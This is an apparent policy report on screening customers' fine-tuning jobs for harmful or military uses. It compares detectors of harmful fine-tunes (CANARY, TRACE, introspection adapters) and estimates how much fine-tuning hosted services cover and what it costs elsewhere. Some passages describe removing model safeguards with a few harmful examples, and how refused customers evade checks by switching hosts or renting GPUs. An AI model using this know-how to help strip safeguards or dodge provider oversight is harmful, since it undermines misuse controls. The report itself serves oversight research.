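In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues trained models to describe what fine-tuning had taught them. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have known habits, such as downplaying fire risks or always choosing the cheapest home. They then trained a single LoRA adapter that made each copy state its habit when asked. They attached this adapter to nine new models that someone could have trained covertly to comply with harmful requests. A program turned each model's answers into a list of five likely habits. The list included the real habit in 57.8% of runs, and at least once for seven of the nine models.

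That figure is close to Egler and colleagues' 56.2%, but the two aren't comparable because Shenoy and colleagues allowed five guesses and tested only harmful models, nine in all. Without harmless models, the test couldn't produce a false-positive rate. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the adapter often reports behaviors the models don't have. It is probably more useful for giving an investigator ideas than for deciding whether to block a job.

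The other two methods score each model, and their inventors report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful model scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) compares a model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes as it reads a prompt) before and after fine-tuning. On a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, the method achieved an AUROC of 1.000 even when only 1% of the training examples contained harmful medical advice. Parekh puts the false-positive rate below 2.5%, but he derived that figure from his choice of cut-off and an assumption about how scores vary for harmless fine-tuning. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later tested the method on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and reported AUROCs of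 only 0.66 to 0.73.

Bao and colleagues' own method, TRACE, uses only the weights. It first subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's to get the change that training made. It then compares this change with those in reference models, some of which learned to comply with harmful requests and others to refuse them or do ordinary tasks. The method approximates the change as

a × (average harmful change) + b × (average harmless change),

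where a and b can't be negative, and the score is a / (a + b). If the best fit has a = 0.3 and b = 0.9, the score is 0.25. This doesn't mean that a quarter of the training examples were harmful, but the score does rise with that share. Across 760 models trained on different mixtures, the two were almost perfectly in order.

In one test, Bao and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same harmful requests, teaching one model in each pair to comply and the other to refuse. A screen that looked only at the requests would have treated the two datasets alike, but TRACE separated the models with an average AUROC of 0.988. In every setting tested, its AUROC averaged over the four base models was between 0.91 and 1.00.

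These results are promising, but CANARY's results also looked promising until someone else tested it. The comparison may be unfair to the older methods, since Bao and colleagues adapted them to their own models and one scored 0.15, far worse than guessing. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a high detection rate at the very low false-positive rates a provider would need. TRACE also needs a new set of reference models for each base model, although four to eight of each kind worked nearly as well as the full set of 16.

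A regulator might be able to use reference models trained on military tasks to identify models that had learned to recognise vehicles in aerial photographs, but if a relief agency trained a model on the same photographs, its weights would probably change in the same way. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), which describes a method for finding bias that someone has planted in a model, reports a related difficulty. The method compares a fine-tuned model's responses with the original's, and it can wrongly flag words learned from a legitimate task as planted content because the auditor doesn't know which tasks the customer trained on.

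### Harmful content and prohibited purpose

All of these methods look for harm in the data or in the model's behaviour, whereas a ban on military adaptation would depend on who uses the model and for what purpose. None of Egler and colleagues' 13 datasets was military, and their agent was given no information about the customer, only its tools, the training file and the names of the two models.

Three invented datasets show how differently a purpose check would have to work. Nobody has submitted these files, so the likely results below are based on the categories that OpenAI and Microsoft publish.

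| Dataset | Example | Likely result of content screening | Possible civilian customer | Possible military customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone maintenance questions | "Motor 3 overheats after ten minutes. What should I check?" | Passes | Company that surveys crops | Reconnaissance unit |
| Captioned aerial images | "Four lorries beside a warehouse, two under covers" | Passes | Relief agency planning deliveries | Unit that selects targets |
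| Battlefield triage notes | "Blast injury, left leg. Tourniquet at 14:10. Treat first." | May fail for violence | Medical charity in a war zone | Army medical service |

The maintenance file contains nothing objectionable, and a model trained on it would still refuse harmful requests, so both content screening and an auditing agent would probably pass it. A knowledgeable reviewer might find clues, such as the part number of a mechanism for dropping objects, but drones also drop seed for farmers and medicine for rescue teams. To judge whether the use is harmful, the reviewer would need to know who flies the aircraft and what it carries.

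Captions that name types of tank and give coordinates make a military purpose more likely, though journalists and war-crimes investigators also identify tanks in aerial images. It would help to know where the images came from, who receives the captions and how quickly. The timing matters because an artillery unit needs results before the target moves, while an insurer assessing storm damage can wait a day.

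The triage notes are the file most likely to fail, even though they are meant for treating the wounded. Their descriptions of injuries could exceed Microsoft's severity limit for violence, as the defence contractor's casualty reports did in the earlier example. An auditing agent might also flag the notes if it mistook them for bad medical advice, as it did with the protein questions. The medical charity would then be blocked along with the army. Whether the army should be blocked depends on whether the ban on "military use" includes medical care or covers only weapons and targeting, which a reviewer could not determine from the notes.

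Content screening would therefore give the wrong result for some customers however the rule was written. A relief agency and an artillery unit could submit the same images and captions, and any check that looks only at the file must treat them alike, however intelligent the reader. Tests on the finished models could not separate the two customers either, because the models would differ only by chance.

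Researchers could test how much this matters by collecting datasets on the same subjects from civilian and military organisations and asking reviewers to sort them, first from the data alone and then with information about the customers. If reviewers did well with the data alone, a provider could detect much military work without asking customers anything. If they did well only with the customer information, the provider would need that information to enforce the rule.

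Much of the information a reviewer needs would have to come from outside the training job. This includes who owns the customer, who is paying for the work, who will operate the model and what people or machines will do with its answers. If the customer is a contractor, the reviewer would also need to identify its client. A company register can confirm an owner and a contract can confirm a client, but a contractor may have promised to keep the contract secret. A company set up to hide a military buyer could also give the reviewer a convincing false account.

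A provider couldn't investigate every customer this thoroughly, but it could use the data to choose which ones to question, such as those whose files concerned drones, aerial images or combat injuries. Most of those customers would probably be civilians, so the questions would have to be quick to answer. The answers could also go out of date. Even if a company's file and answers accurately showed that it was training a model to survey crops, it might win a defence contract a year later.

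## Counts and surveys of where fine-tuning happens

Checks on hosted services miss any fine-tuning done elsewhere, so coverage, the share of fine-tuning that passes through these services, matters as much as the quality of the checks. The fourth premise of the argument is that this share is large enough. Nobody appears to publish a figure for it. The available sources count models, customers, downloads or dollars, and a service can have most of one and hardly any of another.

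### What to count

Suppose 100 firms fine-tune models in a year. Ninety each run ten jobs on a hosted service at $5 a job, and the other ten each run five jobs on rented GPUs at $20,000 a job.

| Measure | Hosted services | Rented GPUs | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Jobs | 900 | 50 | 95% |
| Spending | $4,500 | $1,000,000 | 0.4% |

All three percentages are correct. A regulator worried about damaged safeguards would care most about the number of jobs, because even a small job can damage them. Qi and colleagues needed only ten harmful examples to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards. Spending is a better guide to who is making large changes to a model's abilities, though an imperfect one, since the s1 run improved a model's mathematics for a few tens of dollars.

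Jobs are also an awkward unit to count, because a customer who changes one setting and trains again has run two jobs and made two models for one project. With a low-level training service, it may not be clear where one job ends and the next begins. Counting deployed models would be more useful, but nobody can do that once customers have downloaded the weights.

Coverage also depends on which services count as able to inspect a job. Including low-level training services raises coverage, but their reviewers would have less information for judging a job.

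### What the hosts have published

The best-known count is old. OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) reported that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models in the roughly eight months since the company opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 in August 2023.

Both numbers are imprecise, so the average could have been anywhere from about 11 models per organisation (100,000 models across 9,000 organisations) to 450 (900,000 models across 2,000). Either way, customers typically trained many models, so there must have been far fewer separate projects than models.

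The same announcement shows how different those projects could be. The job-search company Indeed fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to explain its job recommendations. It cut the length of its prompts by 80% and went from under a million messages a month to about 20 million. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, wanted a model that knew American case law. To build it, OpenAI's staff changed every stage of training and added the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of data. A count of models would give Harvey's model the same weight as one trained on ten examples as a test.

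OpenAI probably learned more from Harvey than from thousands of self-service customers. Its researchers worked directly with Harvey and incorporated lawyers' feedback, so they knew what the model was for. OpenAI said it had met dozens of customers about such projects. Such projects look negligible in any count of fine-tuning jobs, but they are the cases where a provider can best judge a customer's purpose.

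No other host appears to have published a comparable count. Companies that sell fine-tuning of open-weight models publish feature lists and customer testimonials instead. For example, Help Net Security quotes two researchers at StackOne, a software company, who describe a good early experience with Crusoe's service. The hosts must know how many jobs they run, because they bill for them, but have commercial reasons to keep the figure from competitors.

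### Public models on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models and datasets for others to download, is the largest public record of fine-tuning outside the closed services. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 1.86 million models there and linked fine-tuned models to the models they were based on, producing large family trees of very different shapes.

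*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) measured downloads instead. Models made by supervised fine-tuning received 21% of downloads and models made by continued pre-training received 16%, so more than a third went to models that someone had trained further after the original developer released them. Another 4% went to quantized models, which store the same weights with less precision to save memory.

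This is good evidence that people widely use fine-tuned open-weight models, but it doesn't show how many fine-tuning jobs they run. A model downloaded a million times represents one successful job, and failed experiments on people's own machines don't appear in the data.

The data also don't show where the training ran. A developer could train an adapter on Tinker, download it and publish it on Hugging Face. It would appear in both Thinking Machines' records and the public count, so adding hosted jobs to public models would count some work twice. An uploader can describe how the training was done but doesn't have to say whose machines it used. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that these descriptions are shorter for models further down the family trees and rely more on templates and automatically generated text.

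Private models are probably the largest omission from Hugging Face's public pages. A company that fine-tunes a model on insurance claims has no reason to share it with competitors, and publishing it might leak customers' details. Armed forces are even less likely to publish their models. The public pages therefore overrepresent hobbyists, researchers and companies that want attention.

These counts also miss fine-tuning done in China. Developers there can publish on local sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope and train on Chinese clouds or their own machines. OpenAI's count would include little of this, since OpenAI doesn't offer its service in mainland China. The missing share could be large, because Chinese companies make several of the open-weight models that people fine-tune most. There seems to be no count of it in English.

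*When Models Meet Users* (2026), a study of what users write about models on Hugging Face, found that discussion of fine-tuning concentrates on smaller models, which need less computing power. About a fifth of the fine-tuning threads were requests for help with fine-tuning itself. One user got around a memory shortage by using models compressed to 4 bits per weight, which worked on both a data-centre A100 and an Nvidia 3090, a graphics card sold for gaming. So some fine-tuning happens on machines that no cloud company owns. The threads can't show how much, because people who train on their own machines are the most likely to need help from strangers, while customers of a hosted service would ask the host.

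### Surveys and spending estimates

A well-designed survey could ask companies that publish nothing whether they had fine-tuned a model in the past year, how many times, at what cost and on whose machines. The surveys and market estimates from 2025 and 2026 cover some of these questions at best.

| Source | Who produced it | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futurum, February 2026 | Technology research company | Main type of AI computing, according to people who choose infrastructure | Where fine-tuning runs; fine-tuning that isn't the main workload |
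| Menlo Ventures, December 2025 | Investor in AI companies | Companies' spending on generative AI | How much of it goes to fine-tuning |
| Forrester, undated | Market-research company | An analyst's view of how common tuned models are | Any number |

Futurum's *AI Workload Priorities Diversify as Enterprises Push Compute Beyond Training* (2026) comes closest to counting where fine-tuning happens. It divides computing into inference (running a finished model), training general models, training specialised models, and fine-tuning. Inference at scale was the main workload for 35% of respondents. Futurum describes the distribution only as balanced, but if the remaining respondents were split evenly among the other three categories, fine-tuning would be the main workload for about 22%.

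Even an exact percentage would be hard to use. A bank that fine-tunes twice a year and runs the model every day would answer "inference". The respondents choose AI infrastructure for their companies, so the sample probably includes many firms that buy or rent GPUs and would tend to miss small firms where one employee uploads a file to a hosted service. This sampling bias would make fine-tuning outside hosted services look more common than it is.

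Spending estimates don't have this problem, but they are too broad to isolate fine-tuning. Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated that companies spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025, up from $11.5 billion in 2024. Of that $37 billion, $19 billion went to applications and $18 billion to the infrastructure beneath them, including any fine-tuning.

A rough calculation suggests that hosted fine-tuning might be a very small share of such a total. Egler and colleagues paid an average of $120 per job in their auditing experiment. At that price, 300,000 jobs, a number consistent with OpenAI's 2024 count, would cost $36 million, or about 0.3% of Menlo's estimate for that year. Many of OpenAI's customers probably paid much less. An estimate of the whole market could easily be off by more than the total spent on hosted fine-tuning, which is the amount a regulator wants to measure.

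Analysts' opinions suggest how fine-tuning divides between hosted services and software that people run themselves. In Forrester's *The market is finally making fine tuned models happen*, an analyst describes tuned models as "a relative trickle" in most enterprises but expects new tools to change that. The examples include Together AI, which hosts training, and Axolotl and Unsloth, programs that people run on machines they own or rent. Growth through Axolotl and Unsloth would not raise the share of fine-tuning that hosted services can see.

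*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes a starker view from Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI applications. Voss says that a tiny elite, such as the coding companies Cursor and Cognition, is training models more than ever, with its own specialists and GPU clusters. He says everyone else has stopped changing models and works on the prompts, tools and tests around them. Arize sells to that second group, so Voss has an interest in the claim. If he is right, the market looks like the invented example with most of the 90 small customers removed, and coverage has fallen on every measure.

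### How OpenAI is closing its service

OpenAI is ending fine-tuning in stages and retiring the models customers built on, which is the clearest recent change in coverage. OpenAI's *Deprecations* and a later version of that page list the dates.

| Date | What OpenAI did or will do |
|---|---|
| April 22, 2026 | Announced that o4-mini, GPT-4.1 nano and several older models would shut down in October, along with their fine-tuned versions |
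| May 7, 2026 | Stopped organisations that had never fine-tuned from creating jobs |
| July 2, 2026 | Stopped organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days from creating jobs |
| October 14, 2026 | Announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini would shut down in January |
| October 23, 2026 | Scheduled shutdown of the first group |
| January 6, 2027 | Remaining customers lose the ability to create jobs |
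| January 14, 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions shut down, with every model tuned from them |

In May, OpenAI promised that customers could keep using their tuned models until it retired the base models. Under the October notice, models from the last new jobs would shut down only eight days after those jobs ended, so a customer who trained a model on January 5 could use it for little more than a week.

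OpenAI also gave only three months' notice. Its policy is to give at least six months before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires a faster schedule. According to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), an article on a small trade site, OpenAI gave no reason.

By late 2026, OpenAI offered few models for fine-tuning. A developer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* wrote that supervised fine-tuning was available only on GPT-4.1 models and reinforcement fine-tuning only on o4-mini. Batista (2026) confirmed in *Fim de uma era*, a report in a Brazilian technology magazine, that OpenAI switched off old versions of GPT-4 and o1 on October 23. OpenAI had scheduled o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano to be shut down the same day. If the developer's list was complete, customers who were already active could still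 tune GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and no one else could tune any model.

It would also mean that reinforcement fine-tuning, the part of OpenAI's service in which the company received customers' graders, ended in October.

OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four models that retire in January. Digital Matters says customers can't repeat their fine-tuning on any other OpenAI model, so they would have to get the same behaviour from Luna through instructions and examples in the prompt.

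### Why OpenAI says it is leaving

OpenAI gave its reasons in an email to developers, which Sawers quotes. It said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, and that writing better prompts is now cheaper and faster than fine-tuning. As a result, the company was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning".

This is plausible, because many of the uses OpenAI promoted in 2024, such as summarising text in a fixed format, are things a newer model can do when asked. Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant whom Sawers also quotes, agrees that fine-tuning works but says it takes too much time and money and carries too much risk compared with the alternatives. Luna's price also supports the argument. Digital Matters reports that Luna costs less per token than any of the four retiring models, but that it reasons before answering by default, which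 can cancel out the saving.

But OpenAI hasn't published figures for the decline, and its own choices may have caused some of it. Customers could fine-tune GPT-4.1 or use a newer model without fine-tuning, and the first option became less attractive as the newer models improved. Low demand for fine-tuning GPT-4.1 therefore doesn't show that customers wouldn't want to fine-tune a newer model.

Developers on OpenAI's forum suspected other motives. In the thread on the wind-down, one thought the company was short of GPUs and might return to fine-tuning when it had more. Another, in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, wondered whether the company was saving money. Neither offered evidence, though either explanation could be true alongside the stated reason.

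The decision went against OpenAI's April 2024 prediction that the vast majority of organisations would eventually have customised models. As recently as 2025, according to Sawers, OpenAI listed fine-tuning among seven lessons for companies adopting AI. A regulator who had relied on those statements to build a system around OpenAI's fine-tuning service would have lost the service within about two years, for commercial reasons unrelated to the rules.

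The closure's effect on coverage depends on where the customers go. If OpenAI runs 30 of 100 jobs a year, other hosts run 30, and customers run 40 on GPUs they control, coverage is 60%.

- If OpenAI's customers move to other hosts, coverage stays at 60%.
- If they give up fine-tuning, 30 of the remaining 70 jobs are hosted and coverage falls to 43%.
- If they move to their own or rented GPUs, it falls to 30%.

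OpenAI's explanation implies that many customers will give up fine-tuning and write longer prompts. The fall to 43% would then look worse than it is, because those customers would still send their instructions to the provider with every request. A company that once trained a model to sort aerial photographs, for example, would have to describe the task each time. The provider might learn as much from those prompts as it would have from a training file, if its terms let it read them.

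### Which closed models customers can still tune

Customers can still fine-tune OpenAI's models through Microsoft after OpenAI closes its own fine-tuning service, because Microsoft sets its own dates. Microsoft lists GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and the three GPT-4.1 models as available for supervised fine-tuning, alongside open-weight models such as Llama and Phi.

In a table of retirement dates last updated in February 2026, GinaLee says that Microsoft's existing customers could fine-tune GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini until at least the end of September 2026 and run the fine-tuned models until March 31, 2027. They can fine-tune GPT-4.1 models until Microsoft retires the base models, and run the fine-tuned versions for a year after that. Even if Microsoft retired GPT-4.1 on the same day as OpenAI, its customers could still be using their fine-tuned versions in January 2028. Microsoft may have changed these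 dates since February.

For a regulator, this is a helpful exception, because customers who move there from OpenAI would still face checks before and after training.

Google has moved in the opposite direction to OpenAI, though for a while its customers also complained that the models they could tune were getting old. Google Cloud supported tuning for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite. In *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer who relied on tuned versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro asked what to do when the model shut down in June 2026, since no newer one could be tuned. In *Allowlist request*, another customer wanted to tune Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for live interviews but found only the 2.5 models in the menu.

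On November 20, 2026, Google made supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Customers can also continue training a model they have already tuned. So Google still considers the service worth extending to recent models, which casts some doubt on the idea that better models make fine-tuning obsolete. But Google's guides describe no screening of a dataset's contents, so the release extends hosted fine-tuning to another model without adding a known check on the data.

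Amazon lets customers tune its own closed models, called Nova, with supervised or reinforcement fine-tuning. Sawers wrote in May 2026 that companies could still fine-tune Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon's Bedrock, but he named no version and cited no document from either company, so the offer may cover only an old model or may have ended.

| Developer | Closed models open to customers' fine-tuning in late 2026 | Where |
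|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, for active existing customers until January 6, 2027 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 family; GPT-4o models at least until the end of September 2026; GPT-5 in private preview | Microsoft |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash; Gemini 2.5 models earlier in the year | Google Cloud |
| Amazon | Nova models | Amazon Bedrock |
| Anthropic | Claude, version unknown, on one journalist's account | Amazon Bedrock |

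Few of these are their developers' strongest models, which weakens the advantage of closed models for enforcing rules. A customer who can't tune the best closed model has less reason to accept supervision to tune an older one, since an open-weight model of similar quality comes with no such conditions.

### More hosts for open-weight models

Other companies were launching hosted fine-tuning services while OpenAI was closing its own. Crusoe announced its service in July 2026, two months after OpenAI stopped accepting new customers. Snowflake's Cortex Training is in public preview. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* describes a service for supervised or reinforcement training of open-weight models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi, all from Chinese developers. The customer writes the training loop and owns the resulting model, as with Tinker.

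These companies evidently expect demand. Crusoe told Help Net Security that more teams were choosing open-weight models because they could keep the finished weights. Suppliers routinely claim demand for new products, and a launch doesn't show that many people use the product. But several companies have now invested in hosted fine-tuning, and at least one customer, ResolveAI, runs very large jobs through Snowflake. That complicates Voss's account, in which the heaviest users train on their own clusters.

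If OpenAI's former customers move to these hosts, hosted services may still cover as much fine-tuning as before, but providers would see less of what customers are doing. Some of these hosts receive the training data in batches and don't receive the grader, and most let customers download the weights. From January 6, Microsoft will be the only one among OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Thinking Machines, Snowflake and Crusoe that both accepts new jobs and publicly describes screening the content of training data.

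Some companies, including Together AI and Crusoe, now both host fine-tuning and rent out clusters of GPUs. A customer who disliked a check on the hosted service could switch to renting raw GPUs from the same company, which would then no longer see the customer's data. A count that assigned each company to one category would miss this switch.

### Why the range is so wide

One can estimate coverage by number of jobs, if only to see where the estimate fails. This one assumes that all hosted services together now run about 500,000 jobs a year, a figure consistent with OpenAI's old count. It also assumes that people upload 300,000 fine-tuned models a year to public sites after training them elsewhere. The second figure is a guess, since the 1.86 million models on Hugging Face accumulated over several years and include many that nobody fine-tuned.

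The number of unpublished training runs for each published model is unknown. If each upload represents two runs, there are 600,000 runs outside hosted services, and hosted services cover 500,000 of 1.1 million runs, or 45%. If each upload represents twenty runs, because of failed attempts and private models, there are 6 million outside hosted services and coverage falls to 8%. Doubling the number of hosted jobs raises these figures to 63% and 14%.

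| Runs outside hosted services per public model | Coverage with 500,000 hosted jobs | Coverage with 1 million hosted jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 63% |
| 20 | 8% | 14% |

No published source helps to choose between a ratio of two and a ratio of twenty, and the true ratio could be outside that range. The data therefore don't support an estimate of coverage by jobs. They only rule out the extremes, since it is clear that hosted services run many jobs and that a lot of fine-tuning happens without them.

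Hosted services probably cover less than half of fine-tuning by spending, because the companies that spend most on training have the staff to manage their own GPUs and usually want control of the weights. Voss's account is consistent with this, though ResolveAI is an exception and there may be many others. For closed models, hosted services cover close to 100% of customers' fine-tuning, because customers have no other way to do it. That figure excludes fine-tuning by the developers' own staff and applies to a shrinking list of models.

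A government could narrow the range fairly cheaply. It could require hosts to report their jobs, customers and GPU-hours each quarter, without details of the data. Companies that rent out GPUs could run a classifier like Rahman and Tajdari's on a sample of their machines to estimate how much training takes place there, although separating fine-tuning from other training would need further work. A survey could ask a random sample of firms where they ran their last five jobs. Activity on machines that people own, or that a government runs on its own premises, would remain the hardest to measure.

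## Prices and known cases of fine-tuning outside hosted services

After a hosted service refuses a job, the customer can take the same data to another host, rent GPUs and train an open-weight model, or buy a machine. These moves mostly cost little money, although the fifth premise of the argument for hosted services is that they are expensive. Lack of skill, inconvenience and attachment to a particular closed model deter some customers, but these obstacles matter least to armed forces.

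### Moving to another hosted service

Hosts compete for each other's customers, so they make switching easy. In early 2026, before OpenAI announced that it was closing its fine-tuning service, GinaLee wrote a post on Microsoft's blog inviting developers to bring their training data to Microsoft, tune GPT-4o there and reuse their OpenAI code. New customers had until March 31 to start with GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini. OpenAI began turning organisations away in May, after that deadline, but they could still tune GPT-4.1 at Microsoft.

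Customers who don't insist on an OpenAI model have more choice. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists open-weight models from DeepSeek, Qwen, NVIDIA and others. Prices per million training tokens range from $0.396 for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to $32 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. OpenAI's remaining fine-tuning customers pay $25 for GPT-4.1 and $5 for GPT-4.1 mini, according to its *Flagship models*. The simpler services require little skill. Crusoe told Help Net Security that customers can start a job "in a few clicks".

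The second service would not know that the first had refused the file unless the two companies shared that information, so a refused customer can try several services. Suppose three services each ran a check as good as the best one in Egler and colleagues' experiment, which caught about 56% of harmful models, and suppose their mistakes were unrelated. All three would catch the same harmful job only 18% of the time (0.56 × 0.56 × 0.56), so a customer who tried each in turn would get through 82% of the time. If the services all ran the same check, the second and third would catch most of what the first had caught. But a single service that checks nothing would let every refused customer through.

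### What 10 million training tokens cost

The price of a job depends on how much text the model processes in training. Together AI's *Fine-Tuning Pricing* gives the usual formula, which is the number of tokens in the dataset times the number of passes through it, plus any tokens used in tests during training. For example, a dataset of 5,000 examples of 500 tokens each, with four passes and no tests, comes to 10 million training tokens.

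Suppose the customer wants to train a LoRA adapter on a model with 8 billion parameters. Tinker charges $0.44 per million tokens for Qwen3-8B, so the job costs

10 × $0.44 = $4.40.

The alternative is to rent GPU. Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* lists an Nvidia H100 at $4.39 an hour, billed by the second. NVIDIA's *Performance*, a set of benchmarks from late 2024, reports that each H100 processed 23,406 tokens a second when training a LoRA adapter on Llama 3 8B. At that speed, the job takes 10,000,000 / 23,406 = 427 seconds, or about seven minutes, and costs

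(427 / 3,600) × $4.39 = $0.52.

This calculation assumes that the Qwen and Llama models need the same amount of computation per token, and that a single GPU is as fast as each of the eight in NVIDIA's test. Both assumptions are reasonable. It also assumes, unrealistically, that the customer matches the speed NVIDIA's engineers got from their own software and pays only for training time. At a quarter of that speed, training takes 28 minutes and costs $2.08. An extra hour to install software, copy the model and test it brings the total to $6.47, more than Tinker charges.

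| Model | Where it is trained | Cost of 10 million training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | $250 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | OpenAI | $50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Tinker | $320 |
| Qwen3-8B | Tinker | $4.40 |
| Llama 3 8B | One rented H100, NVIDIA's speed, no setup | $0.52 |
| Llama 3 8B | One rented H100, a quarter of that speed, one hour of setup | $6.47 |
| Llama 3 70B | Eight rented H100s, NVIDIA's speed, no setup | $4.42 |
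| Llama 3 70B | Eight rented H100s, a quarter of that speed, one hour of setup | $53 |

Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, put Tinker at roughly two to four times the cost of raw GPUs for small models. He works for Beam, which sells GPU time, but his range fits this calculation if a customer reaches between a quarter and half of NVIDIA's speed and doesn't count setup. An industry benchmark offers a rough check for the 70-billion-parameter model. NVIDIA reported that one machine with eight H100s completed a standard LoRA job on Llama 2 70B in just over 28 minutes, which would cost about $16 at Runpod's price. That job used a different amount of data, but the cost is still in the tens of dollars.

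Rental prices vary widely, but not enough to matter for a job this small. Spheron, a GPU-rental company, found rates from about $2.20 to $12.29 an hour in *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026). At the highest rate, seven minutes of training costs $1.46. The customer's own time is a much larger expense. If an engineer paid $100 an hour spends a day getting the first job to work, that costs $800, more than all the GPU bills in the table combined. This is mostly a one-off cost, since the same script will run the next job.

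A shortage could be a bigger obstacle than the price. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, marks on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a shortage of all types of GPU and reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Customers who hadn't reserved capacity could struggle to find any. Some providers sell short reservations at a higher price. *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026), by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, gives $5.97 per H100-hour for prepaid blocks on AWS. One GPU for half an hour is also much easier to find than thousands for a month, and such a small job can run on an older card if necessary. Runpod lists the RTX 3090, a gaming card, at $0.50 an hour.

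### Training on a machine of one's own

Owning the hardware costs more, but no provider sees the job. NVIDIA sells a desktop computer for AI work, the DGX Spark, with enough memory to fine-tune fairly large models. In February 2026, NVIDIA raised the computer's price from $3,999 to $4,699 because memory was scarce (*2/23/2026 Price Change Announcement*, 2026).

In one article, NVIDIA claims that the machine reaches a peak of 53,657.6 tokens a second for LoRA training on Llama 3.1 8B, but the table below that claim gives 6,969.59. The lower number is more credible, because a customer who followed NVIDIA's own guide got about 9,000, as reported in *DGX Spark PyTorch LLM training throughput up to 8x slower than expected*, a post on the company's forum. At 6,970 tokens a second, the 10-million-token job would take 24 minutes.

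Larger models take longer to train but are still practical. NVIDIA's table lists a peak of about 760 tokens a second for LoRA training on a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B. At that speed, 10 million tokens would take under four hours. In its *NVIDIA DGX Spark Case Study*, the analyst firm Signal65 measured about 425 tokens a second in an overnight LoRA run. At that speed, 10 million tokens would take six and a half hours. Signal65 recommends that a small team use the machine by day and train on it overnight.

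A customer would have to run about 1,070 jobs at Tinker's price of $4.40 to spend as much as the Spark costs. According to Spheron, a single H100 costs $25,000 to $35,000 without a server, which would pay for eight to eleven months of continuous rental from Runpod. Few customers would buy hardware just to save money on small jobs. They might buy it for privacy, and Signal65 advertises that no data leaves the building. Both a hospital and someone with a prohibited dataset would value that privacy, so the purchase would reveal very little about the buyer's intentions.

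### Skill, size and the cost of running the model

OVHcloud, a French cloud company, sells GPU time and so has an interest in making fine-tuning look easy. It published a walkthrough in which an employee fine-tunes a small Llama model on one rented GPU to answer questions about OVHcloud's products. The employee uses another language model to turn the company's documentation into training questions and answers, and says the process is much less complicated than it was two years earlier. Crusoe, which sells hosted fine-tuning and benefits if the alternative looks hard, lists idle clusters, hardware failures and scattered tools among the problems customers face when they do it themselves.

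Both descriptions are probably right, but for models of different sizes. The model in OVHcloud's walkthrough has a billion parameters and needs only 3 to 4 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 5,600 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, so storing them alone would take 70 H100s. The largest cluster Runpod lets customers start without contacting sales has 64 GPUs. A customer could instead rent 20 of Nvidia's newer B300s for about $216 an hour, but would still need more memory for the training itself. Storing the weights less precisely would reduce the memory needed, but the cluster would still need an engineer who has run one before. On Tinker, the same customer would pay $320 for 10 million tokens and write a short script. Customers who want to fine-tune the largest open-weight models therefore depend more on hosted services.

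The customer must also run the finished model somewhere. For 100,000 messages a month, each with 500 tokens of input and 100 of output, OpenAI would charge about $72 to run a tuned GPT-4.1 mini. Renting even a modest GPU, such as Nvidia's L4 at Runpod's $0.69 an hour, costs about $500 if it stays on all month. The customer could reduce that by switching the machine off when it isn't needed, but this takes more work. A few hundred dollars a month and some maintenance may be reason enough for a business sorting its mail to fix a rejected dataset and stay with the hosted service, but the cost would be negligible for a serious military project.

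### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

A customer who is refused and has to use an open-weight model loses whatever advantage the closed model had. The Singapore Consensus puts the lag of advanced open-weight models at several months. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. These estimates compare general ability across many tests, so the gap on any one task may be much larger or smaller. With a lag of months, refusing access to a closed model only delays a project until an open-weight model of similar ability comes out.

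Most of the best closed models can't be fine-tuned, so a customer who wants to fine-tune loses less capability by using an open-weight model than the gap between the best open-weight and best closed models. Tinker's customers can tune GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which are far newer than GPT-4.1 and almost certainly more capable, so a customer refused by OpenAI could well end up with a better model.

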